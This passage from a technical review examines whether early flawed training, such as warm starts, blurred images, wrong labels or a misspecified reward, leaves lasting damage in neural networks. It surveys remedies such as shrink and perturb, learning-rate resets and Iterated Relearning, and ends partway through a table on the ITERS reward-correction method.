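They also tried to locate the damage by giving parts of the network new random weights at the switch. They divided the ResNet into six parts, from the first layer to the output layer, and had to reset the last four or five to match a fresh network. Keeping the remaining one or two parts did not speed up training. This looks like deep damage, because the problem lay well below the output layer.

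Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes (the number of images used for each weight update) at which warm-started networks performed about as well on held-out images as networks trained from random initial weights. But the warm-started networks then took about as long to train, so a designer would have gained nothing by keeping the old weights.

### Shrinking the old weights

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy between continuing and restarting, which they called shrink and perturb. Each time the data change, every weight θ shrinks towards zero and receives a small random nudge:

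θ ← λθ + p, where p ~ N(0, σ²)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and p is random noise with variance σ². This is an ordinary warm start when λ = 1 and there is no noise, and a fresh start when λ = 0 and the noise is as large as the usual initial weights. Ash and Adams found that settings in between closed the gap while keeping much of the time saved by warm starting.

Shrinking a network's weights can make it less confident while preserving how it ranks the classes. If a network has L layers, no bias terms, and activations that leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, multiplying all its weights by a positive factor λ multiplies its output scores by λ^L. Suppose a six-layer network of this kind chooses between two classes and scores the correct one 10 higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99995. With λ = 0.6, the difference falls to 0.47 and the probability to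 0.61. The error signal for an image is proportional to one minus the correct class's probability, so it rises from 0.00005 to 0.39. Images from the first phase can then influence the weights again, alongside the new images.

ResNets respond differently because they contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying the weights just before a batch normalisation step by λ leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient 1/λ times as large. Relative to the size of the weights, each SGD step is then 1/λ² times as large, or 2.8 times for λ = 0.6. Part of the benefit of shrink and perturb in a ResNet may therefore come from an effectively higher learning rate.

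Later comparisons have mostly favoured shrink and perturb. According to *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), techniques designed to keep a network trainable preserved its ability to reduce the training loss but did not improve generalisation. Standard regularisation and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) helped more, and reinitialisation methods such as shrink and perturb worked best. An experimenter who monitored only a corrected run's training loss could therefore conclude that a remedy had worked even though the gap in held-out performance remained.

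*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) compares warm-started networks, trained for 100 epochs on half of the data and then 100 on all of it, with a control trained for 100 epochs on all of it. With a penalty on large weights, the warm-started network beat the control in most of the smaller models, but not in VGG-16, a larger network. In VGG-16, shrink and perturb sometimes beat the control, and so did resetting only the last layer. This last result differs from what Berariu and colleagues found in a ResNet, so how deep the damage goes may depend on the architecture. The networks that beat the control had trained for twice as many epochs, so their lead does not prove that the first phase left no damage.

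### Blurred images and critical periods

In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which poor sensory input causes permanent harm. Kittens that spend their first months with one eye covered, for example, may never see well with it. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in image classifiers by imitating a cataract. For the first t0 epochs, they reduced each CIFAR-10 image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. Then they removed the blur and trained for 160 more epochs. The control trained only on clean images, for 160 epochs.

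If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower than the control's, with up to three times the error. Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of additional training could undo the effect. The damage was greater in networks with more layers.

One experiment moved a 40-epoch window of blur through training to find when a network is most vulnerable. Every network had the same amount of blur, so the differences came from its timing. Windows starting around epoch 30, in the middle of the rapid learning phase, did the most harm, and late ones did little or none.

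The kind of deficit also mattered. Turning the images upside down had no lasting effect, and neither did permuting the labels, which changes the names of the classes but not the pictures. Replacing the images with white noise did some damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain this surprising order by what the network can learn from each deficit. Noise carries no information about real images. Blurred images carry enough for the network to learn from, but it also learns from them that fine structure does not exist. The result also fits the idea of legacy features, which holds that the harmful features are those good enough for the network to keep.

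Permuted labels are the closest of these deficits to a wrong reward, because the inputs are normal and only the targets are wrong. The same features are useful before and after the labels are corrected, so the network mainly has to relearn which output goes with which class. By analogy, a wrong reward should do little lasting damage if it requires the agent to notice the same things as the correct one. It is more dangerous if the agent can earn it while ignoring information it will need later.

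Pawlak's 2025 rerun of these experiments tested 17 kinds of image corruption at moderate strength. Three, including changes in brightness, caused no measurable gap after the switch. Eight, including fog and motion blur, caused a gap of less than two percentage points, and six, including pixelation and JPEG compression, caused a larger one. Stronger versions of pixelation, blur and noise did more damage. The most damaging first phase Pawlak tried used just 1,000 uncorrupted images, 2 per cent of the training set.

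Achille and colleagues also looked inside their networks, which a comparison of scores cannot do. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Summed over a set of weights w, it is

tr(F) = E[‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²],

where p_w(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x. The sum rose steeply early in normal training and then fell, even while accuracy went on improving. Sensitivity to blur followed the same rise and fall.

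In a normally trained network, most of the information was in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blurred images, it was in the top layers, and it largely stayed there when the images became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, the network could partly reorganise. Training on upside-down images did not disturb how information was distributed across the layers. The first-layer filters, which respond to small patterns in the image, gave more direct evidence of damage. Normal networks had filters for fine detail, but networks that saw sharp images only after the critical period never acquired them. These results are good evidence of deep damage, at least under Achille and colleagues' training procedure.

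### A higher learning rate at the switch

Achille and colleagues trained the corrected network and the control for the same number of clean epochs, but probably at different learning rates. In their main experiment, the rate fell by 3 per cent every epoch. If this decay continued through the switch to clean images, a network with 60 epochs of blur began its clean training at 16 per cent of the initial rate (0.97^60), and one with 100 epochs of blur began at 5 per cent, while the control began at the full rate. These ratios stayed the same at every later clean epoch, so the sum of the rates over all 160 clean epochs was also 16 or 5 per cent of the control's.

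The learning-rate schedule also complicates experiments that vary when the blurred images appear. Blur late in training comes when the rate is low, so it can change the weights only slightly. Very early blur changes them a lot, but the network then has plenty of training at a high rate in which to recover. Blur in between could therefore do the most lasting harm even if the network has no special period of vulnerability.

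Pawlak tested the effect of the learning rate by resetting it when the clean phase began. In a ResNet-18 with an initial rate of 0.1 and the same 3 per cent decay, he reproduced the damage from both blur and the small subset. Resetting the rate to 0.1 eliminated the gap after training on 1,000 images and almost eliminated the gap after training on blurred images. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. A restart at 0.001 increased the damage when the first phase had lasted 20 or 40 epochs, because without the restart the rate would still have been 0.054 or 0.030.

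With the reset, the corrected and from-scratch runs had the same number of clean epochs and the same starting learning rate, so the comparison is fairer than the original. Much of the damage that seemed permanent therefore persisted because the training steps were too small to repair it. The small gap that remained after blur might be lasting damage, but Pawlak set no equivalence margin, so it is hard to judge whether the gap matters.

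The recovery doesn't prove that the damage was shallow. A high learning rate can overwrite old features, in which case the network recovers by learning them again, much as it would after a restart. To help distinguish this from shallow damage, one could compare how many clean epochs a reset network and a fresh one need to reach a given accuracy. If they needed the same number, the reset network probably kept little of use from the first phase. Pawlak reports final accuracy rather than recovery times, and the settings with which Ash and Adams closed their gap saved no time.

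### What constant learning rates can rule out

Achille and colleagues had already tested whether a falling learning rate causes the critical period. They repeated the blur experiment at a constant rate of 0.001 and found a similar pattern, although the critical period lasted longer. They also found a critical period when they used Adam, and when they trained a network without convolutional layers to classify handwritten digits at a constant rate of 0.005. They concluded that the falling rate could not explain the critical period.

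These results show that the damage can occur without the decay, but not that a higher learning rate at the switch would fail to repair it. The constant rate of 0.001 was only a fiftieth of the initial rate in the main experiment. Pawlak argues that a low or fixed rate can trap a network in a narrow region of possible weights. Both findings can be true, since a network may fail to recover at 0.001 but recover at 0.1.

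A NeurIPS reviewer of Ash and Adams's *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020) raised a similar worry, that a fixed learning rate of 0.001 could itself cause poor generalisation and distort the comparison. The control's 56.2 per cent accuracy with SGD supports this, because a ResNet-18 can do far better on CIFAR-10. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) reports 94.8 per cent for ordinary training. A gap between two badly trained networks may not hold for well-trained ones.

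Ash and Adams then ran a test with a standard learning-rate schedule. They began with 100 images and added 10,000 at a time, training for 350 epochs at each stage. The warm-started network still fell behind, and shrink and perturb still solved the problem. The schedule probably restarted with every new batch. If so, this result counts against the idea that restarting it is always enough. But the network went through several warm starts, whereas Pawlak's had only one, and Berariu and colleagues found that the harm grows with the number of stages.

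The idea behind Pawlak's remedy came from Berariu and colleagues. Their warm-started networks did worse than fresh ones even when both phases used the same constant learning rate, but a rate ten times higher in the second phase reduced the gap substantially. They suggest that a fresh network's early updates are noisy, partly because it still responds to irrelevant features such as background patterns. The noise keeps the network from settling in a narrow minimum, a set of weights where small changes would sharply increase the loss. A pretrained network already filters out many of those features, so its updates are less noisy and it settles too soon. A higher learning rate amplifies the remaining noise. They present this explanation as a conjecture that needs further evidence.

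*Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization* (2023) describes similar behaviour in networks whose first training phase used a low learning rate. If the later rate was no higher than the first, the network stayed close to where it was and hardly improved. A much higher rate could make training unstable, after which the network settled in a distant and better minimum. A moderate increase was not enough, so an experimenter who tries only one modestly higher rate might wrongly conclude that the damage is permanent.

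The strongest argument that learning rates are not the whole story comes from a mathematical model. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks whose layers only multiply and add, which makes their learning simple enough to describe with differential equations. In one version, two pathways process the same input and add their outputs, like two eyes. Suppose a feature should have strength s in the output, and the pathways currently contribute a and b. The weights of the second pathway then change at a rate proportional to

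(the pathway's other weights) × (s − a − b).

If the second pathway is blocked early in training, the first one learns the whole feature and a reaches s. When the block ends, the term in the last bracket is already zero, so the second pathway learns nothing. Kleinman and colleagues found that this effect grew with depth, and that blocking a pathway late in training had almost no effect.

Raising the learning rate does not help in this model, because the update is zero at any learning rate. A real network trained on small batches has noisy updates, and large steps can move it out of a solution that would be permanent in the model. The model therefore explains how a critical period can arise without a falling learning rate, but it doesn't contradict Pawlak's result.

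The two-pathway model also shows why a lasting change may not show up in accuracy scores. The combined output is correct whichever pathway learned the feature, so accuracy would be the same even though the internal features differ. But in another version, where the network had to fill in missing entries of a table, early training on a different task worsened its predictions when brittle features from that task were good enough to explain the data in the second.

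On this evidence, whether a gap persists depends on the training procedure, because a gap that remains at one learning rate may close at a higher one.

### The missing third run

These studies rarely include all three runs. In the table below, A is the corrected run, B is the from-scratch run and C is the never-misspecified run.

| Study | First phase | Second phase | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams | Half of the images, until fitted | All images | A and B |
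| Berariu and colleagues | Half of the images, usually 350 epochs | All images, 500 epochs | A and B |
| Achille and colleagues | Blurred images, t0 epochs | Clean images, 160 epochs | A and B |
| Pawlak | Corrupted images or 1,000 intact ones, varying length | All images, clean, 160 epochs | A and B, possibly C |
| *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* | Half of the images, 100 epochs | All images, 100 epochs | A and B |
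| Raj and Gandhi | Blurred images, 40 epochs | Mostly clean images, 160 epochs | A and C |

Pawlak plots two clean controls. One is a point for a network trained for 160 clean epochs, which is a from-scratch run. The other is a horizontal line for a clean model "trained for the same number of epochs", which could mean 160 epochs or the total length of the corrected run. A never-misspecified run would have to get longer as the first phase does, so a flat line would fit only if the extra epochs didn't change its accuracy.

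The missing run probably matters little for the original blur experiment. The learning rate decays by 3 per cent per epoch and is below 1 per cent of its initial value after 160 epochs, so more clean epochs on the same schedule would hardly change the control. The missing run matters more if the experimenter resets the learning rate, because a network that trained on clean images before the switch might also benefit from a reset and then outperform the from-scratch run.

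In a warm-start experiment, the third, never-misspecified run should also match the corrected run in weight updates rather than epochs. An epoch on half of CIFAR-10 contains half as many updates as an epoch on all of it. The first phase in Berariu and colleagues' experiment, 350 epochs on the half set, is therefore equivalent to 175 full epochs, and a never-misspecified run would need 675 epochs rather than 850. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes another way of reinitialising networks, includes a warm-start test that trains for 1,000 epochs before the new data arrive and 100 afterwards, to balance the number of updates in the two phases.

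### When the test set changes the answer

Raj and Gandhi dispute the claim that early blur is simply harmful. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with strong blur for the first 13 and weaker blur for the next 27. For the remaining 160 epochs, most images were sharp, but about 20 per cent were still blurred to keep the network from forgetting the earlier stages. The control used only sharp images for all 200 epochs.

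Blurring the images early in training raised a ResNet-18's error on ordinary test images from 5.24 to 6.92 per cent, but lowered its average error on test images with added noise, snow and other corruptions from 25.03 to 18.78 per cent. A designer who corrects a reward could likewise misjudge the lasting effect of the wrong one if the held-out levels represent only some of the conditions in which the policy will operate.

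Most of the improvement probably came from including some blurred images in training, rather than from showing them first. When Raj and Gandhi mixed 20 per cent blurred images into the whole of training, the average error on corrupted images was 18.02 per cent, against 17.58 per cent for their schedule in the same set of experiments. The error on ordinary images was lower with mixing, at 6.18 per cent against 6.63 per cent.

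Another of their tests was closer to a corrected run. It trained a network on strongly blurred images for 20 epochs, then on only sharp images for 180. The network's error on ordinary images was 20.21 per cent, almost four times the control's 5.43 per cent. Raj and Gandhi attribute this to forgetting, because the network never saw blurred images again. But forgetting blurred images should not make a network so much worse at sharp ones, especially after 180 epochs of training on them. The result also conflicts with that of Achille and colleagues, who found severe damage only after 40 to 60 epochs of blur. It needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence of lasting harm.

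Average accuracy can hide damage even on the right test set. In another experiment, Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes during the first phase. Overall accuracy could remain high afterwards, but the network frequently mistook images from the unaffected classes for the affected ones. When half of the classes had been corrupted, it often confused classes in one half with classes in the other, but made no extra mistakes among the classes that had always been clean. Pawlak found that raising the learning rate helped less with this problem. A wrong reward that applied only in certain situations might leave a similarly local defect, so it is worth comparing a corrected policy with its controls separately on levels where the reward was wrong and levels where it was right.

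## Early wrong labels and changing data in reinforcement learning

Wrong labels resemble a wrong reward more closely than blurred images do. Igl and colleagues trained image classifiers on wrong labels, then corrected the labels and kept training for a long time. They argued from the results that ordinary reinforcement learning may do similar damage even when the reward is correct, because an agent's training data keep changing as it improves.

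### Labels corrected over 1,000 epochs

The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. The training data were faulty at first, improved at a steady rate over the first 1,000 epochs and were fully correct for the remaining 1,500. The test data were correct throughout.

Igl and colleagues tried three kinds of fault:

- With wrong labels, every image starts with a random incorrect label, and a fixed number of images get their correct labels back after each epoch.
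- With noisy labels, the incorrect labels also change at random every epoch, so the network can't memorise them.
- With a growing dataset, all the labels are correct, but the network starts with a small fraction of the images and gets more after each epoch. Images repeat within an epoch, to keep the number of weight updates constant.

Each fault loosely resembles something that happens in reinforcement learning. Many agents include a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The critic's errors can be consistent, like wrong labels, or fluctuating, like noisy labels. The growing dataset resembles the data an agent collects as its policy improves and it reaches more of its environment.

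| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error | Test error relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout (control) | 0.17% | 14.8% | 1.00 |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% | 16.8% | 1.14 |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% | 1.30 |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% | 1.58 |

The training errors differ by at most 0.03 percentage points, well within their margins of 0.08 or 0.09. The test errors differ by 2.0, 4.4 and 8.6 points, and each test error has a margin between 0.43 and 0.83. The 2.0-point gap, for noisy labels, is therefore the least certain. Test accuracy had levelled off by the end of training in every case.

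The control trained on correct data for all 2,500 epochs, so it is a never-misspecified run. The experiment has no separate from-scratch run of 1,500 epochs, but the learning rate was constant, so the control's checkpoint at epoch 1,500 can take its place. Less training on correct labels is unlikely to explain the gaps, because in a later experiment fresh networks matched the control's test accuracy within 1,000 epochs.

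This is persistent degradation, at least at the low learning rate used (0.0003). Larger steps after the correction might have closed the gap, so Pawlak's objection applies here too.

The growing dataset did the most harm, even though its labels were never wrong. This is consistent with the warm-start experiments, where partial data also did harm.

The harm from wrong labels seems to conflict with the finding by Achille and colleagues that permuted labels have no lasting effect. But permuted labels require the same features as correct ones, whereas random wrong labels scatter the pictures of each class across all the others. As the labels improve, a pattern emerges. Suppose a fraction f of the labels is correct and the rest are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The correct label is then the most common one for each class once

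f > (1 − f)/9, or f > 0.1.

The labels pass that point at epoch 100. For the next 900 epochs, the network learns from informative but unreliable labels, which could produce features good enough to keep but worse than those it would have learned from correct labels.

### Mediocre features do more harm than useless ones

Igl and colleagues tested two predictions of their legacy-feature hypothesis. The first is that early features should do lasting harm only if they are relevant to the final task but not ideal for it. The second is that a network that reuses such features should need more of them to tell the images apart, because each one is less general.

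To test these predictions, they replaced the gradual correction with a single switch. They trained a network for 700 epochs on data in which a fixed fraction f was unmodified, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset. By varying f, they could produce first-phase features ranging from nearly useless to ideal.

They measured that quality with a linear predictor. All the layers of the network except the last turn an image x into a list of numbers, φ(x). The experimenter freezes these layers, discards the last one and trains a new last layer,

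softmax(Wφ(x) + b),

on the correct training data. Only W and b can change, so the predictor's test accuracy shows how useful the existing features are for the real task. They did this once after the first phase, to measure the features the network brought to the switch, and again after the second, to measure how good its features finally became.

Final performance was hardly affected when the early features were nearly useless (about 30 per cent accuracy with the linear predictor), but it dropped markedly when they supported about 60 per cent accuracy. The networks with the smallest f did well, although they would have ended up worst if the harm simply grew with the amount of bad data.

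Both measurements of the final score used a new last layer trained on correct labels, so a last layer left over from the first phase can't explain the drop. The damage must be in the features beneath the last layer, which agrees with the resetting experiments of Berariu and colleagues.

If rewards behave like labels, the final held-out gap may be largest for a moderately wrong reward. An experimenter who tests only an absurd reward could find full recovery and wrongly conclude that milder mistakes are even safer. A better experiment would try several degrees of misspecification and use a linear predictor to measure the features at each switch. In reinforcement learning, the predictor could learn to reproduce a good policy's actions.

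For the second prediction, they collected the features of all 10,000 test images in a matrix Φ, with one row per image, and calculated its singular value decomposition,

Φ = UΣVᵀ.

Each column of V is a direction in which the images' features differ, and the matching singular value in Σ gives its strength. The values fall off more slowly after the largest when a network relies on many features than when it relies on a few strong ones. As predicted, they fell off more slowly in networks with mediocre early features than in networks whose early features were nearly useless or ideal.

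This evidence is weaker than the first result because it shows that the damaged networks used more features, but not that the extra features were left over from the first phase. Memorising individual images might also spread a representation over many directions.

### Why dead neurons are an unlikely cause

A rival explanation is that early training leaves the network less able to change. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every image, the unit always outputs zero, receives no error signal and stops learning. If enough units stop learning, the network would have less capacity to learn the correct data.

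Igl and colleagues argue that dead neurons can't be the main cause of the drop, because networks trained first on almost entirely faulty data generalised well in the end. Those networks had also gone through 700 epochs of training and an even larger change of data at the switch, so a loss of flexibility should have caused them at least as much trouble as the others. The networks in the first experiment could also still fit the correct labels, with final training errors all between 0.17 and 0.20 per cent.

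The argument holds for an image classifier whose data changes once. An agent's data may change continually over hundreds of millions of steps, and dead neurons could matter more in that case.

### Copying the answers into a fresh network

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Igl and colleagues used the networks damaged in the 2,500-epoch experiment as teachers. Each student started from new random weights and trained for 1,000 epochs to match the class its teacher chose for each training image, without ever seeing the true labels. The students still reached the test accuracy of a network trained on correct data throughout, far above their teachers' accuracy.

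The teachers' answers on the training images were therefore sound, and the damage was in how the networks computed them. A teacher with poor features can memorise the right answer for each training image and still fail on new images. The student learns from those answers and does not acquire the teacher's poor features.

This result is not very surprising, because the teacher trained on wrong labels misclassified only about 100 of the 50,000 training images (a training error of 0.20 per cent). Its student therefore learned from labels that were 99.8 per cent correct, which is almost the same as training a fresh network on the true labels. The experiment confirms that a fresh network avoids the damage, but it adds little to what was already clear from the training errors.

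Distillation is more useful in reinforcement learning because there is no list of correct actions for retraining from scratch. A trained policy may be the best available source of correct actions, and a student can learn from it far faster than by trial and error.

### Iterated Relearning

Igl and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Iterated Relearning, or ITER:

1. Train a policy and its critic by ordinary reinforcement learning.
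2. Create a student policy and critic with new random weights.
3. Train the student to imitate the current networks, which act as the teacher.
4. Discard the teacher and continue reinforcement learning with the student.
5. Repeat as often as needed.

The student minimises a loss with four terms:

L = α_π L_π + α_V L_V + L_PG + λ L_TD.

L_π measures the difference between the action probabilities of teacher and student, averaged over the situations the teacher encounters. L_V is the squared difference between their value estimates. The other two terms are ordinary reinforcement learning losses for the policy and the critic, calculated on the same data. The weights α_π and α_V fall to zero during distillation, so by the end the student learns only from the reward.

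In the sequential version of ITER, the student learns from stored data after the teacher has stopped training. In the parallel version, both learn from each new batch, so the teacher changes slightly while the student imitates it. The student still sees much less change than a network that trains from the beginning. The two versions performed about equally well, and the main experiments used the parallel one. Igl notes in *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that performance sometimes dropped slightly when a student took over but always recovered very quickly to the same level or better.

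The first test used Multiroom, a gridworld where the agent passes through one to four connected rooms to reach a goal, with a new random layout in each episode. Over 12 seeds, ITER outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its advantage was larger in layouts with more rooms. The proposed reason is that the agent learns harder layouts later, after more changes in its data have damaged its features. Harder layouts also leave more room for improvement, so other successful methods would probably show the same pattern.

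Procgen is a stricter test than Multiroom because it tests agents on unseen levels, whereas Multiroom draws its training and test layouts from the same very large set. The agents trained on 500 levels in each of six games, with five runs per game. ITER raised the average score on unseen levels, both for PPO and for a version with strong additional regularisation. In Climber, it improved the score on unseen levels but not on training levels, as the legacy-feature hypothesis predicts. In BigFish, it improved both, so better features may not be ITER's only benefit.

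The length of the distillation phase also mattered. In Boxoban, a puzzle in which the agent moves boxes onto targets, a length that worked early in training was too short once the policy became more complex, but doubling the length from the start slowed learning. A student that does worse than its teacher may therefore have had too little time to copy it.

### What the reinforcement learning results leave open

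The reward was correct and unchanged in all of these experiments, so none of them included a corrected run. The training data changed as a result of learning. As a policy improves, the agent visits new states, and the values of those states also change because they depend on what the agent will do next. The critic's training targets change too, since they are partly based on its own earlier estimates.

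There is also no control without these changes. The classifier could train on correct data from the first epoch, but an agent can't collect a good policy's data before it has a good policy. The evidence that changing data damage agents is therefore indirect. ITER reduces how much the data change during each network's training, and agents trained with it generalise better, but the improvement could have another cause.

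A corrected run and a never-misspecified run both go through the ordinary changes of reinforcement learning, so comparing them isolates the additional effect of switching the reward. If the two runs score equally well, both may still have poor features.

Alternatively, distillation may improve generalisation by itself. Igl and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that image classifiers can improve by learning from a teacher with the same architecture, even if the training data never changed. In *Representation Convergence* (2025), two PPO agents generalised better on Procgen when they were trained together with a penalty for disagreement between their policies. The paper interprets the benefit as a form of regularisation. ITER also trains a student to agree with another network, which could explain some of the student's improvement.

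The data used for distillation also affect how well the student generalises. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) distils finished policies into fresh networks. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target from different directions. Students trained on two, four and eight directions all had returns of 1.16 or 1.17 on those directions, but their returns on new directions were 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 respectively. With four training directions, averaging a hundred students instead of using one raised the return on new directions from 0.78 to 0.98.

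In a harder gridworld, Weltevrede and colleagues found that students generalised better when the teacher gave demonstrations from a wider range of starting points. ITER's student learns from a changing teacher over tens of millions of frames, which may give it more varied examples than the final policy alone would. So a student outperforming its teacher does not prove that the teacher's features were damaged.

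### Distilling the controls as well

An experimenter can account for the general benefits of distillation by applying it to the controls too. As before, let A and C be the final held-out scores of the corrected and never-misspecified runs, and let S_A and S_C be the scores of fresh students that copy them. The gap between the runs then splits into two parts:

C − A = (S_C − S_A) + [(S_A − A) − (S_C − C)]

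The first part is the gap that remains between the students. The second is the additional benefit of distillation for the corrected run.

Suppose the corrected run (A) scores 0.68 and the control (C) scores 0.80, while their students score 0.77 and 0.82. Distillation adds 0.09 to the corrected run's score and 0.02 to the control's, so starting from fresh weights narrows the gap from 0.12 to 0.05. This is good evidence that the corrected network had poor features. The remaining gap must come from what the teachers taught their students. For example, the corrected policy may choose worse actions on the training levels.

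A fair comparison requires both teachers to label the same states. Otherwise the corrected policy's student might do worse only because its teacher visited fewer kinds of situation, as Weltevrede and colleagues' results suggest. The students should also learn only from the teachers' outputs. ITER's additional reinforcement learning terms improved scores, but they let the student improve on its teacher, which would make it harder to distinguish damaged features from bad behaviour.

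### Overwriting the old features

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) support the idea that old features cause the gap but dispute that the damage is permanent. They trained image classifiers for 70 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on all of it. The networks trained on all the images from the start served as a never-misspecified control.

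They controlled the effective learning rate, which under gradient descent is η/‖θ‖², where η is the ordinary learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights. If the weights double in size during the first phase, resetting η to its original value gives only a quarter of the original effective rate. The same scaling makes updates relatively larger when shrink and perturb reduces a ResNet's weights.

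Lyle and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights to their initial size during training and raised the learning rate again for the second phase. The networks then reached the same final test accuracy whether they had started with 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images. Raising the learning rate without controlling the size of the weights worked less well.

They also measured how much the features changed. For each layer, they calculated

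C_t = f_t f_tᵀ/‖f_t‖²,

where f_t contains the layer's outputs for a set of training images at step t. Each entry of C_t describes how similar two images look to that layer. The distance between C_t and C_{t+T} shows how much the layer's view of the images changed over T steps. In the second phase, the networks with rescaled weights changed their features more than the others, even though the weight updates were of similar size.

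This fits the legacy-feature hypothesis well, since the gap disappeared when the networks replaced more of their old features. Measuring feature change would also be useful after a reward correction. If a policy changes its behaviour but barely changes its features, it is probably reusing what it learned under the wrong reward.

However, changing the features is not enough on its own. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network, similar to a language model, on arithmetic. They found that after they added a type of normalisation, a high effective learning rate did not lead to good generalisation until they also limited the size of the normalisation's scaling weights.

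The results on dead neurons were mixed. Training setups with more dead neurons in total had larger gaps, but networks that started with less data and had relatively more dead neurons did not necessarily have a large gap. This agrees with the earlier argument that dead neurons are not the main cause.

Raising the learning rate was less reliable in reinforcement learning. On Atari games, agents that made few updates per step of experience did about as well with repeated increases as with a single gradual decrease. Agents that made many updates improved in several games but became unstable in others. Repeated increases during the first 40 million frames, followed by a constant rate, gave large and consistent improvements. As with ITER, the reward never changed, so these results don't show whether the method would repair a policy after its reward is corrected.

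### Gradual and sudden changes

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) argues that experiments exaggerate the loss of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data, by switching tasks too abruptly. Across four benchmarks, networks kept more plasticity when one task blended gradually into the next. This might suggest correcting a reward in small steps.

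The 2,500-epoch experiment is a reason for doubt, since the labels were corrected over 1,000 epochs and the harm still lasted. The results may differ because of what happens to the old solution. Liu and Mou explain their result with a model in which the loss changes from f(x) to g(x) = f(Wx), where x is the network's weights and W is a matrix close to the identity. If x* was the best nearby solution before the change, the best nearby solution afterward is W⁻¹x*. Gradient descent can follow the solution as it moves if each change is small enough.

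In this model, the new solution has the same loss as the old one because g(W⁻¹x*) = f(x*), so staying close to the old solution is always safe. The legacy-feature hypothesis concerns cases where staying close is unsafe because the old features fit the new training data but generalise badly. In those cases, a gradual correction could help the network keep those features.

### Measuring lost plasticity in agents

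Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity directly while agents learned to control simulated bodies. At intervals, they gave a network a small test task, which was to reproduce its own current outputs with a random offset added to each one. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial error that the network can remove in a fixed number of steps:

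P = (L_before − L_after)/L_before.

Each offset is the sine of a random angle, so the initial squared error is about 0.5 per output for any network. A network that reduces this error to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8, and one that reduces it only to 0.4 has a plasticity of 0.2. Measurements from different points in training are comparable because the starting error is always about the same.

The agents lost the most plasticity early in training. Noise in their observations or actions could speed up the loss on harder tasks, but sometimes helped preserve plasticity on easier ones. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that unstable value estimates, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity, were the main cause of failure in the hardest noisy settings. An unstable critic can ruin behaviour on the training task, whereas legacy features should mainly harm performance on new levels.

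This test measures whether a network can still fit new targets. The damaged CIFAR-10 classifiers did that almost perfectly, so a high score does not rule out legacy features. For this reason, *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports separate measures of continued learning in training and of the gap between training and test performance.

The two problems may have opposite symptoms. Researchers often treat a representation with few active directions as a sign of lost plasticity, but the classifiers with legacy features used more directions than healthy ones. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that compressing a representation into fewer directions helps generalisation when the data are stable but can trap the network when the data change. A final policy that generalises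 well may therefore still be hard to correct.

Researchers do not agree on why agents lose plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the loss to shrinking gradients and to the network responding more and more similarly to different training examples. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the loss in PPO agents with continuous actions to a collapse of the random variation in their actions. The size of that variation is a single number, separate from the network that chooses the average action. If the variation collapsed during training on a wrong reward, the agent might explore too little after the reward was corrected, even with good features, and a student that copied its policy exactly would have the same problem.

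## Reinforcement learning agents whose reward is changed part-way

Iterated Relearning gave agents fresh networks but never changed their reward. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) changed the reward partway through training with a method called ITERS. Developers often train an agent for a while, watch what it does, adjust the reward and continue with the same policy. ITERS automates this manual process.

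### A reward corrected by feedback

After every 10,000 or 20,000 steps, ITERS collects the ten episodes that score best under the current reward. A user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and indicates what was wrong with it, such as a particular series of actions. The method then creates 10,000 variations of the marked stretch, keeping the objectionable part and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour, and the agent continues training on

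new reward = original reward − λ × predicted number of marks,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, a simple program took the user's place and marked behaviour according to a fixed rule.

Gajcin and colleagues tried this in three environments, with three seeds for each value of λ. They compared the corrected agent with one trained on the true reward and one trained only on the wrong reward.

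| Environment | What the wrong reward omits | λ that matched the true-reward agent | λ that fell short | Average marks at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | A penalty for turning | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.05 | 3 |
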